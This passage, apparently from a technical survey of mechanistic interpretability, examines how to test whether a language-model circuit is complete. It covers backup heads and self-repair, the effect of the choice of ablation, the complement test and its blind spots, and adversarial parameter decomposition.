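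Chen and colleagues ran three existing search methods on the toy model in the noising direction. ACDC, a greedy search over connections, and Edge Pruning, which trains a mask over connections, each kept one head of the OR gate. EAP, which estimates every connection's effect from gradients, kept neither, because it evaluates each connection with all the others intact, and an OR connection has no effect in that state.

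A search that rewards faithfulness and penalizes size does best by keeping one sender from each OR gate and discarding the rest, since the extra senders add connections without improving faithfulness. Better optimization of this objective would therefore not recover the discarded senders.

#### Combining the two directions

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose adding a connection's noising effect to its denoising effect and selecting connections by the sum. Running the noising and denoising searches separately also sorts the connections by gate type. Connections only noising finds belong to AND gates, those only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those both find belong to ADDER gates. The sorting works only if the two searches return about the same number of connections. Otherwise it mislabels many ADDER connections.

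A test of the gate labels on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small removed either one or two connections into the same receiver, 30 times per receiver. For OR gates, removing one connection barely affected the output. For AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two, and for ADDER gates the second removal added to the damage. The OR gates mostly joined heads of the same class, such as several Induction heads feeding one S-Inhibition head.

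They then compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections, on the indirect object task and two others. Removing a circuit found by the combined method hurt the model more than removing one found by noising alone, and the difference was largest for EAP. They report this gain in completeness only as plotted curves. They also measured it with the complement test, which can miss a backup that depends on the circuit, so the gain doesn't show that a greedy search for witness sets would find less incompleteness.

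Stability was measured by running each search with 30 random seeds and counting the connections on which pairs of the resulting circuits disagreed. The table shows how much the combined method reduced the average disagreement on the indirect object task.

| Connections in the circuit | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

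The reductions grow with circuit size, which the paper explains by larger circuits containing more OR gates. As a share of circuit size, though, they are fairly flat, at 8% to 10% for Edge Pruning and 2% to 3.4% for ACDC. The paper doesn't give the disagreements themselves, so a reduction of 8.4 connections could be most of the instability or a small part of it. For Edge Pruning, the combined method also averages two separately trained masks, which would make the result less dependent on the seed even if neither mask had recovered an OR gate.

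Faithfulness barely changed for ACDC and Edge Pruning, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better than existing ones. We should expect such a small change if the recovered branches are redundant, because adding a branch doesn't improve faithfulness when the circuit already contains another that does the same thing.

### A backup head that became active

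The parallel branches of an OR gate all work in the intact model. A backup head does little until something else is missing. Wang and colleagues found eight of them by repeating the measurement that had led them to the Name Movers, which they call path patching. To measure a head's direct effect on the output, path patching does the following:

1. Run the model on a task sentence and store every head's output.
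2. Run it on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and store the output of the head under study.
3. Run the task sentence again, using the output from step 2 for the head under study and the outputs from step 1 for all the others. The MLPs compute normally.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of the first run.

Freezing the other heads keeps them from reacting to the change, so the comparison isolates what the head itself writes to the output. The first scan picked out the three Name Movers and the two Negative Name Movers. When the team ablated the Name Movers and scanned again, heads that had contributed little became the main contributors. The Negative Name Movers pushed less strongly against the right name, and head 10.7, one of the two, began to push towards it.

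The team calls its choice of eight arbitrary. Some S-Inhibition heads also had a positive effect after the ablation, and several heads just under the 2% cutoff could together be a sizeable omission.

A head's behaviour in the intact model is a poor guide to what it does as a backup, and only four of the eight backup heads behave like Name Movers in that model. Head 11.2 attends mostly to the subject and favours the wrong name, yet removing it from a circuit that had already lost the Name Movers and four other backups lowered the logit difference from 1.37 to 0.95. This was the largest drop from removing any of the six backups in this sequence. The order of removal matters, since a head counts for more when fewer substitutes remain, but removing 9.7 after 11.2 lowered the logit difference by only 0.14.

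#### How common self-repair is

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, and they have also found it in models other than GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind and tested it on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of the recovery came from another attention layer increasing its contribution. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top prediction and lowered it less after the ablation.

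Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 small developed backup heads because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues say their Chinchilla result disproves this, because DeepMind trained that model without dropout. The result shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but dropout could still have strengthened it in GPT-2. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* reports that fine-tuning on the indirect object task steadily increased the self-repair that follows ablation of Name Mover 9.9, until the trend changed abruptly. The paper suggests that dropout increased the number of backup heads during fine-tuning, but didn't test this.

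Ablating a layer is a drastic intervention, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads and used ordinary text from the models' training data. They define self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in many late-layer heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied a great deal from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's lost contribution.

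Only part of self-repair comes from backup heads. In the indirect object task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after ablation of the Name Movers to the two Negative heads. These heads lower the logits of names that earlier heads have promoted, so they have less to suppress once the Name Movers are gone. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated ten heads that retrieve the answer in the larger GPT-2 XL. The rest of the network recovered 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from other heads and MLPs contributing more and the remainder from weaker suppression and a change in normalization.

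Self-repair doesn't always raise the incompleteness score. The 26-head circuit contains both Negative heads, and the completeness test leaves every MLP in place, so these components can compensate for removed heads in the circuit as well as in the model. Self-repair raises the score when the circuit run prevents a response that the model run allows, most directly when the response comes from heads outside the circuit.

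#### Whether an idle head belongs in the circuit

If a circuit is meant to explain how the model completes an ordinary sentence, there is a case for leaving out backup heads, which contribute almost nothing to that completion. McGrath and colleagues observe that self-repair protects the model against ablations that will never occur in normal use. There is also no obvious point at which to stop adding backup heads, because ablating each new $K$ may activate more of them, and a circuit that included them all could approach the size of the model.

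However, Rushing and Nanda report that the Backup Name Movers, though idle on this task, do move names on more general text. When the pair gave the backups the same residual stream input that the Name Movers receive, the backups started to move names too. This suggests that the two groups respond to the same signal, and that the backups are inactive when the Name Movers have already processed it. If so, the split between main heads and backups partly reflects which heads come earlier in the model.

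Including the substitutes is also useful in practice, because someone who wants to remove a behaviour by ablating its circuit has to know about them. In the sentences that Gong and colleagues tested, ablating the three Name Movers reduced the model's logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Ablating them together with the eight backups reduced it by 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects.

Whether a circuit should include backup heads depends on what the researcher claims about it. A researcher who claims only to explain the intact model can leave the backups out, but should expect the circuit to fail the completeness test. The backups have to be included if the claim is to predict what happens when heads are removed. The completeness criterion tests this second claim because it must hold for every $K$. A circuit can serve both purposes if it lists each backup separately, along with the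 ablation that activates it.

One experiment distinguishes a backup from a parallel mechanism by removing $K$ from the full model while holding the suspect component at its output in the intact model. Performance should survive if the component is a parallel mechanism, because it was already doing the job, and collapse if it is a backup, because it had not started. When Gong and colleagues did this with the heads their method had identified as backups, the logit difference fell sharply.

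### A disturbance from the ablation

The circuit run behind an incompleteness score is further from normal operation than the model run. For a greedy set of four to seven heads, the model run ablates only those heads. The circuit run ablates 122 to 125 of the 144 heads at every position, and the remaining heads at positions where the circuit doesn't use them. Later heads receive a combination of averages that may not correspond to any sentence. Rushing and Nanda stress that training doesn't prepare models for such states, so the models' behaviour can be erratic and easy to misread.

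They found one mechanism in detail. Before a transformer computes its logits, a normalization step divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the model divides by less and amplifies everything that remains. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, the right token's logit changes by

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE,$$

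where $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. The first term is repair that no component performs. In one head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, $S$ was larger than $S'$ for 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Across models, normalization made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, a figure that Rushing and Nanda describe as a rough indication.

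This effect is probably too small to explain the largest scores in the indirect object circuit, which use a difference between two logits. If the divisor shrinks by about 2%, a logit of 15 rises by about 0.3, but a logit difference of 3.56 rises by only 0.07. For a score of 3.09 with the better run at 3.56, rescaling would have to shrink the other run's logit difference more than sevenfold. Normalization inside the network, or heads that attend to the wrong tokens because their inputs are strange, could still have a much larger effect.

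The choice of ablation can also determine whether a component counts as missing. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm they know exactly because it was compiled rather than trained. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The model uses the information carried by one connection only for token positions, which are the same in every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Resample ablation preserves it, so a circuit without the connection works equally well. All three search methods they tried recovered the correct circuit perfectly when the search used the same kind of ablation as the definition of that circuit.

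A comparison of seven earlier studies of language models found that no two used the same ablation method. The number of reference sentences also matters. The indirect object circuit's faithfulness rose steadily as the average included more sentences, whereas Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template. An average over seven sentences still retains some information about the particular names in them. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes each replacement value as a dose, so setting a component to zero and setting it to its average are the same intervention at different strengths.

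A tester can check whether a large score depends on the ablation method by repeating the measurement for the same $K$ with a larger reference set, with outputs from single sentences, and with the normalization divisor frozen. Changing the ablation also changes the faithfulness gap, so the tester should measure how much each score exceeds the empty set's score under the same method. A gap that appears under only one method is weak evidence of missing heads.

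Gong and colleagues used a different control to test whether removing the Name Movers specifically reveals the backups, or whether any equally disruptive ablation would. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how far they shifted the model's predictions. Their method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time when the Name Movers were removed, but only about 40% of the time, worse than chance, when the matched sets were. The backups' response therefore depends on which heads are missing, and is hard to explain as a general reaction to disturbance. Holding the normalization fixed made the signal clearer.

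### A harmful component inside the circuit

Deleting a component from the circuit sometimes eliminates a large score, as with the pair of cancelling constants in Niels and Iván's toy model. A tester might then conclude that the circuit contains something unnecessary.

Whenever a harmful component produces a large score, the circuit also lacks something relevant, usually whatever offsets the harm in the full model. A circuit with every component that is relevant in Chang and Bergen's sense scores 0 for every $K$, and adding an irrelevant component to it does no harm. In the toy model, adding the second constant fixes the circuit just as well as deleting the first.

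Real models contain a lot of this opposition. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that components that seem to compensate for an ablated head were already pushing against it in the intact model, and identifies seven such heads in the indirect object task. It also cites Oskin's work on 18 models, where contributions opposing the predicted token were typically about seven times as large as those supporting it. If a circuit includes only one side of this opposition, its output can be far from the model's even if each of its heads is important.

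The Negative Name Movers are the obvious candidates for explaining a large score in the 26-head circuit, and three of the four published greedy sets contain at least one of them. That is weak evidence, because removing a Negative head from both the model and the circuit can widen the gap between them for several reasons. For example, it could improve the model's performance more than the circuit's because the model has more heads left that promote the correct name.

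To test a head $h$ that remains in the circuit, delete it from the circuit but not from the model, and compute

$$\left|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{h\})) - F(M \setminus K)\right|.$$

If this is much smaller than the original score, $h$ contributes to the large score. The next step is to ablate $h$ in the model, with and without $K$. If the model's performance changes, the model uses $h$, and the better fix is to find the component missing from the circuit that offsets $h$. Deleting $h$ from the circuit would lower the score but make the circuit a worse description of the model.

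### From a witness set to the missing component

To get from a witness set to the components that the circuit lacks, the tester can restore outside components to $C \setminus K$ one at a time and measure how much of the gap each one closes:

$$g(v) = 1 - \frac{\left|F((C \setminus K) \cup \{v\}) - F(M \setminus K)\right|}{\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|}$$

A component with $g(v) = 1$ closes the whole gap, one with $g(v) = 0$ changes nothing, and a negative value means the gap widens. Ranking the outside components by $g$ gives a list of candidates.

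In the four-component model, removing the witness set $\{N_1, N_2\}$ leaves the circuit with only $S$, so it scores 0, and leaves the model with $S$ and $B$, so it scores 1. Restoring $B$ to the circuit raises the circuit's score to 1, so $g(B) = 1$. If we add a fifth component $D$ that is unrelated to the task, $g(D) = 0$, so $g$ correctly ranks $B$ above $D$.

The procedure can fail if the circuit lacks more than one component. Suppose the backup consists of two components, $B_1$ and $B_2$, and works only if both are present. Restoring either one alone leaves the circuit at 0, so both get $g = 0$, and denoising misses this AND gate. The tester can find it by instead ablating outside components from $M \setminus K$ one at a time and recording how far performance falls. However, that test misses two backups that can each do the whole job.

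| What the circuit lacks | Restore one component to $C \setminus K$ | Ablate one component from $M \setminus K$ |
|---|---|---|
| $B$ | Performance rises from 0 to 1 | Performance falls from 1 to 0 |
| $B_1$ and $B_2$, either of which is enough | Either one raises it to 1 | Neither changes it |
| $B_1$ and $B_2$, both of which are necessary | Neither changes it | Either one lowers it to 0 |

Running both tests finds the missing components in all three cases, but it can still fail for mixtures, such as two interchangeable backups that each have two parts. The tester would then have to restore components in pairs, or restore whole layers and narrow down from there.

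At one second per evaluation, restoring the 118 outside heads one at a time takes about two minutes, and restoring every pair takes just under two hours. The candidates should also include the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit leaves them out. Testing all 3,574 candidates that Zhang and colleagues considered would take about an hour.

Published methods cover parts of this procedure. Zhang and colleagues' search for missing heads covers the case $K = \varnothing$. Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation comes closer to the full procedure. The analyst supplies a set of heads to remove. For every other head, the method measures how much ablating it changes the model's predictions, first with the supplied set present and then with it removed, and ranks the heads by the increase. With three Name Movers removed, 141 candidates remain, so the method needs only 284 evaluations.

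This ranking recovers the documented backups well, reaching the 94% given above, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 77% for the best that used only the damaged model. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on single components in the intact model can always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant head, because the two can look identical until the main heads are removed.

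The documented backups are the heads whose direct effect stood out after the Name Movers were ablated, so a method that looks for heads that matter more after the same ablation has an advantage in finding them. A head can also rank highly without being dormant. In an OR gate, ablating $A_2$ has no effect while $A_1$ is present and a large effect once $A_1$ is gone, although $A_2$ produces the same output throughout. Holding the head at its intact output, as described above, would show whether it was dormant or, like $A_2$, active all along.

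Gong and colleagues do not use an adversarial search, since they choose the removed set from prior knowledge of the circuit. A tester could use a witness set instead. For the four greedy sets that Wang and colleagues published, restoring and ablating each outside head would take 944 evaluations, or about 16 minutes.

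## How later circuit studies test completeness

Some later researchers kept the test that removes subsets from both the circuit and the model, but mostly left out the greedy search. Others replaced the subset test with the complement test, which needs only one measurement.

### Entity tracking in Llama-7B and its fine-tuned versions

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, a study of how Llama-7B recalls which object is in which box, uses two of Wang and colleagues' three methods for choosing $K$, random selection and selection by functional group. It omits the third, greedy search, without explanation.

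They used a greedy procedure to test minimality rather than completeness. For each head $v$, they ranked the other heads in its group by how much accuracy $v$ preserves once that head is removed, and put up to the top 30% into $K$. Using a whole group as $K$ would not have worked, because no single head can make up for the loss of a group as large as the Value Fetchers, which had 50 heads at that stage. The procedure pruned the circuit from 90 heads to 72. It looks for heads that can replace one another, as a search for witness sets would, but it never runs the full model, so it can't reveal a head missing from the circuit.

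The pruning also removed every head that didn't help the circuit, including any that worked against the right answer. Such heads probably exist. The researchers took a larger circuit found in a fine-tuned model and ran it inside Llama-7B. Its accuracy was 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the full Llama-7B. They suspect the circuit did better because it left out harmful heads.

The Llama-7B circuit's largest score was 0.21, and the researchers concluded that the circuit was "not perfectly complete". They suggested that other heads take part in the task, or that backup heads become active after the ablation, but they ran no experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

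They repeated the test on circuits of 175 heads in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions of Llama-7B that became better at the task after fine-tuning on arithmetic. Goat-7B was fine-tuned with LoRA (a method that trains a small add-on to the weights) and FLoat-7B without it. The table gives accuracy after removing $K$.

| $K$ | Goat-7B model | Goat-7B circuit | Score | FLoat-7B model | FLoat-7B circuit | Score |
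|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (mean of 20 draws) | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Value Fetcher | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.08 | **0.43** |
| Position Transmitter | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Position Detector | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Structure Reader | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

The largest score, 0.43, is more than half of FLoat-7B's intact accuracy of 0.82. The circuit with this score is perfectly faithful, since its accuracy is also 0.82 when it runs alone.

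The researchers call both circuits almost complete except for the Value Fetchers. I would be less generous, because most of the small scores carry little information. Each prompt has seven boxes, so guessing among their contents gives an accuracy of about 0.14. After a random removal, or the removal of either Position group, neither network's accuracy exceeds 0.20. Only the Value Fetcher and Structure Reader rows compare the circuit with a model that can still do the task, and in those rows the two agree closely only for Goat-7B's Structure Readers.

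### Off-by-one addition in Gemma-2

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, included greedily chosen subsets in their completeness test. They studied how the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, a Google language model, continues a list such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=" with 7. Their circuit has 18 of the model's 672 attention heads. Eight detect that the earlier answers were unexpected, six carry the "add one" rule to the last position, and four in the final two layers seem to finalize the output.

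Their $F$ is the logit of the ordinary answer, 6, minus the logit of the off-by-one answer, 7, so a lower value means better performance. The full model scores −1.26 on off-by-one prompts and 7.17 on ordinary addition. The circuit alone scores 0.56 on off-by-one prompts, which Ye and colleagues convert into a faithfulness of

$$\frac{7.17 - 0.56}{7.17 - (-1.26)} = 78.4\%.$$

The percentage doesn't show the change of sign. A score of 0.56 means that the circuit alone still gives the ordinary answer the higher logit on average. The incompleteness score is therefore 1.82 at $K = \varnothing$, before the tester removes anything.

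Ye and colleagues chose $K$ in several ways, including at random and greedily, and plotted the results. They give no table of scores and don't describe the greedy rule, so it is unclear how thoroughly they searched for sets that widen the gap. Most points fall slightly below the line of equal scores, and they call the circuit "partially complete". Because a lower $F$ is better here, points below the line mean that the model outperforms the circuit, the reverse of Wang and colleagues' plot. The model also outperforms the circuit at $K = \varnothing$, so the plotted gaps may come largely from the circuit's imperfect faithfulness.

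When $K$ was the whole group of eight heads or the whole group of six, both networks went back to ordinary addition. This supports the account of what those heads do, but it is weak evidence of completeness because neither network could do the task anymore.

Ye and colleagues then looked for the missing heads. They added each outside head to the circuit in turn and measured faithfulness again. This is the restoration test from the previous section with $K$ empty, so it can find heads that are active in the normal model but not dormant backups. Seven heads changed faithfulness by more than 1.5 points:

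- Six raised it. Adding all six brought the circuit to 89%.
- The seventh, head 36.6, lowered it. Adding this head as well brought the circuit back down to 82%.

A circuit chosen for the highest faithfulness would leave out head 36.6, but a complete one would include it, because it is part of the full model and affects the output. Of the seven heads, four behave like the group that carries the "add one" rule, one behaves like the final group, and two fit no group, so the original account of the circuit was missing at least two kinds of head. Ye and colleagues don't report a new subset test on the enlarged circuits.

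### From every subset to one

The meaning of the completeness test changed as more studies used it. For Wang and colleagues, random subsets were only one way to look for a large gap between circuit and model. By 2024, "Have Faith in Faithfulness" treated the test as a comparison of the two under random ablations, which leaves out the search for the worst case.

Others changed the quantity itself. Chen and colleagues trace one redefinition to papers from 2022 and 2023, whose criterion is that task performance should degrade badly when the circuit is gone. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a normalized version of this complement test and cite Wang and colleagues among its sources:

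$$\text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{F(M \setminus C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

$F(\varnothing)$ is the performance with every component ablated. The result is the share of performance that remains after removing the circuit, so 0 is a perfect score and 1 means removing it had no effect.

The absolute value of the numerator is the incompleteness score at $K = C$, so this is the original test applied to a single subset. The denominator only rescales the score to make tasks with different ranges of $F$ comparable.

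Completeness scores are easy to misread because studies differ on whether a higher score is better. Chen and colleagues measure the distance between the intact model and the model without the circuit, so a larger number is better. Arora and colleagues aim for "low completeness" but then praise one of their methods for its "high completeness", by which they seem to mean a value near 0.

#### Why researchers switched

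The reason Chen and colleagues give, taken from two 2024 papers, is that testers who sample too few subsets get an unreliable approximation. The calculations for ten random draws showed that this is a fair criticism of random sampling. With $K = C$ there is nothing to sample, so two teams that use the same ablation and sentences will get the same number.

The complement test avoids sampling error by computing the exact gap for one subset instead of estimating it over all subsets, but it can miss a large gap in another subset. A greedy search also addresses the sampling problem, because it looks for subsets with large gaps instead of relying on random draws to find them.

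Circuit size is another reason to switch. The circuits that Arora and colleagues study contain individual MLP neurons, and a circuit of 200 neurons has about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ subsets, which is too many to test. But a greedy search of the size Wang and colleagues used would still take only about a thousand evaluations of each network.

### Results from 2026

Circuits usually pass the complement test easily. Arora and colleagues tested circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example choosing "are" after "The parents". About 200 neurons, selected with the better of their two ranking methods, were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over four versions of the task with 40 test pairs each.

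*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses a greedy method to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to exactly 0% in 69 cases and to at most 0.44%, or one test sequence in 225, in the other six.

They present this as a test of necessity, which describes it better than completeness does. If we read it as a test of completeness, the results conflict with their other findings. In the largest model, two circuits extracted from fresh samples of the same kind of input shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections. If a connection found in only one of the circuits matters, the other circuit is incomplete, and if it doesn't matter, the circuit that has it contains something unnecessary.

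Many of these connections matter. The researchers varied how common the words were across five conditions and took the connections found in all five as a shared core. Adding the connections that appeared in only one condition raised the core's accuracy by about 0.12 in the smallest model and 0.76 in the largest, while equal numbers of random connections added only 1–3%. The added connections helped nearly as much on inputs from the other conditions as on inputs from their own. So the circuits differ in connections that the model can use, but removing any one circuit still stops the model from copying.

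An even smaller set can pass the complement test. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) covers circuits for distinguishing living from non-living things in GPT-2, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. In all four models, ablating only the 20 highest-ranked connections left less than a tenth of the original performance. Circuits that can do the task alone are often much larger, so passing the complement test doesn't show that a circuit can do the task.

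### What the complement test misses

In the four-component model, the circuit $\{S, N_1, N_2\}$ gets a perfect result on the complement test even though it lacks the backup $B$, because removing the circuit also removes $S$, which $B$ needs.

In terms of gates, $N_1$, $N_2$ and $B$ feed an OR gate, and its output joins $S$ in an AND gate. Breaking one input of an AND gate stops it. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that the smallest circuit that does best on the complement test needs every connection of each OR and ADDER gate but only one connection of each AND gate. Their proof assumes that each gate feeds the output directly. When gates are stacked, as they are here, the AND gate can also keep the test from detecting connections missing from the OR gate behind it.

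The table applies three tests to six possible circuits. The last column gives the largest incompleteness score over all $K$ inside the circuit.

| Circuit | Circuit alone | Model without the circuit | Largest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{S\}$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $\{N_1, N_2\}$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\{N_1, N_2, B\}$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $\{S, N_1\}$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $\{S, N_1, N_2\}$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $\{S, N_1, N_2, B\}$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

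Only $\{N_1, N_2\}$ fails the complement test. $\{S\}$ passes even though it can't do the task alone. Of the 16 subsets of the model, nine pass the complement test, and seven of those are also faithful. Only the whole model passes at every $K$.

If components are all-or-nothing and removing one never helps, a circuit passes the test exactly when every group of components that can do the task alone includes at least one member of the circuit. The model then has no route to the answer that avoids the circuit entirely, which is what someone needs to know if they want to switch a behaviour off. This rules out the separate second mechanism $C_2$ from the earlier example. The circuit can still leave out any component whose routes to the answer all pass through the circuit somewhere.

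A failed complement test also shows that a circuit is incomplete, with $K = C$ as the witness set. For example, the claim that the three Name Movers are the whole indirect object circuit fails, because removing them from GPT-2 small reduces the logit difference by only 5%, so the formula gives about 0.95. Adding the four S-Inhibition heads would probably be enough to pass the test, even though this seven-head circuit has none of the eight backup heads.

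The complement test should also be less sensitive to the choice of ablation than running the circuit alone, because removing a small circuit leaves most of the model running normally. In experiments with circuits that Senthil Kumar extracted by retraining, switching from one kind of ablation to another sometimes cut accuracy to zero, and the results suggest that this sensitivity grows with the number of ablated connections.

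Testing one more subset per layer would catch many of the missing backups. For each layer $\ell$, the tester removes the circuit's components in layer $\ell$ and later from both the circuit and the model. This takes at most 12 subsets in GPT-2 small. Starting at layer 9 removes all the Name Movers, Negative Name Movers and Backup Name Movers but keeps everything they rely on, so any backup head missing from the circuit would still get the inputs it needs to take over. This works only if the heads a backup relies on are in earlier layers than the heads it replaces.

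### How much of the damage is specific

Removing enough of any model will break it, so a drop in performance is hard to interpret without a baseline. The simplest baseline is a random removal of the same size. Senthil Kumar reports a median accuracy of 0.52 on the indirect object task after cutting a retrained circuit's connections, and 0.98 after cutting equally many random ones. If accuracy means preferring the right name to the wrong one, 0.52 is close to chance. Only 15% of the circuit's connections mattered when cut alone, so cutting them all at once hides a lot of redundancy within the circuit.

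Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, added a harder comparison. They extracted circuits for six tasks, from addition to science questions, in five models, then measured how much performance on each task fell when they removed its own circuit and when they removed the other tasks' circuits. With circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on average by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. With a second method of ranking components, the difference was 5.4 points.

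The explanation is that circuits for different tasks overlap. With the first method, the circuits for two different tasks shared on average 56% of their combined components, and most of the shared components were MLP blocks. MLP blocks made up more than 90% of the circuits in the two Gemma-2 models. A circuit like this can pass the complement test because it contains components that the model needs for nearly everything.

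With circuits of individual neurons, by contrast, removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on it far more than removing another task's circuit. But the neurons varied so much between examples that those appearing in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Circuits made only of attention heads, such as the indirect object circuit, avoid the problem with MLP blocks, though a head can also serve many tasks. A tester who reports that performance collapsed after a removal should therefore also report how the model does on an unrelated task after the same removal.

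### Statistical tests without a search

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) turns comparisons of this kind into formal tests that don't search over subsets. One test compares the scores of the intact model and the model without the circuit, sentence by sentence. If the circuit performs the whole task, the rest of the model should score no higher on sentences where the intact model scores high than on others, so the two sets of scores should be statistically independent. A more lenient test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing randomly drawn circuits.

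They applied their tests to six circuits. The circuits built into synthetic models met the ideal criteria, and those found in trained models met them to varying degrees. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites this work for the view that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity.

These tests check whether a drop is larger than chance would produce, which the plain complement test doesn't do. But they still remove the whole circuit. In the four-component model, $B$ scores 0 on every sentence once $S$ is removed. A constant score is independent of any other variable, so the circuit without $B$ passes again.

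A tester could run the same statistics on a smaller $K$, such as the three Name Movers, but would have to choose that $K$ before looking at the scores or check it on new sentences.

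## Adversarial ablation of components outside the circuit

Running a circuit alone removes everything outside it at once, but the output might still change if the tester removed only some of the outside components. Researchers who work on parameter decomposition therefore require the output to survive the removal of any selection of them. Since 2026 they have also used an adversary, an optimizer that searches for the most damaging selection. The adversary plays the same role as the greedy search of Wang and colleagues, but removes components from outside the circuit.

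### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into many small parts that add up to the original weights. Only a few parts should matter on any one input, and removing the others in any combination should leave the output unchanged. The parts that matter then serve as a circuit for that input. A part can spread over several attention heads, so researchers don't have to assume that heads are the right units.

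*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypothetical decomposition to explain why keeping the relevant parts and removing all the others together is too weak a check. The decomposition has one part for each training sentence, built so that this part alone gives the model's output on that sentence. It passes the check on every training sentence, but it is only a lookup table, which anyone could build without looking inside the model. A stricter check requires the output to stay correct when some of the other parts are left in place. This rules out the lookup table, because the parts for other sentences interfere with the right one.

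The stricter requirement also allows researchers to combine explanations. Suppose the parts in $S_1$ explain the output on one sentence and the parts in $S_2$ explain it on another. Keeping both sets should still give the right output on the first sentence, because the extra parts from $S_2$ are parts outside $S_1$ that the researcher has left in.

### From one combination to the worst one

The first method, introduced by Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained on a single combination of ablations per input. They used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered, kept the highest-ranked parts and removed the rest together. They then trained the parts so that the reduced model matched the original. They considered it computationally infeasible to measure importance exactly, because that would take one run for every possible combination of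 ablations. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the ranking with a trained function that gives each part an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 on each input. They multiplied each part by a mask:

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

A part with $g = 1$ always keeps its full strength. A part with $g = 0$ has the mask $r$, so it can be absent, intact or anything in between. The output should stay about the same for every choice of the $r$ values. Because there are infinitely many choices, each $r$ was drawn uniformly at random during training, on the reasoning that this gives every combination some chance of being checked. The experiments covered only toy models.

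Random draws can badly underestimate the worst case, as they did for subsets of the indirect object circuit. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions without an adversary, an adversary could afterwards find masks that gave worse-than-random results. The 2026 method therefore adds an adversarial loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \max_{r}\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} D\big(f(x_b \mid W),\, f(x_b \mid W'(r))\big)$$

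Here $x_1, \dots, x_B$ are the texts in a batch, and $W$ and $W'(r)$ are the original and masked weights. $D$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the masked model's next-token probabilities are from the original's and is 0 if they are identical. The adversary approximates the maximum by gradient ascent, repeatedly moving the $r$ values in the direction that raises $D$ and clipping them to the range from 0 to 1. Training meanwhile adjusts the parts and the importance function to lower $D$.

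The full training objective adds four other terms:

- The same divergence under random $r$ values keeps training from stalling early, and from neglecting average performance for the sake of the worst case.
- A penalty on the importances keeps the number of important parts small. Without it, the function could rate every part as important and pass trivially.
- A penalty on parts that are important on many inputs pushes training to separate unrelated mechanisms that share a part.
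- A penalty on the remainder, meaning whatever the parts leave unexplained in the original weights, keeps it small. The remainder always has importance 0, so the adversary can ablate it too.

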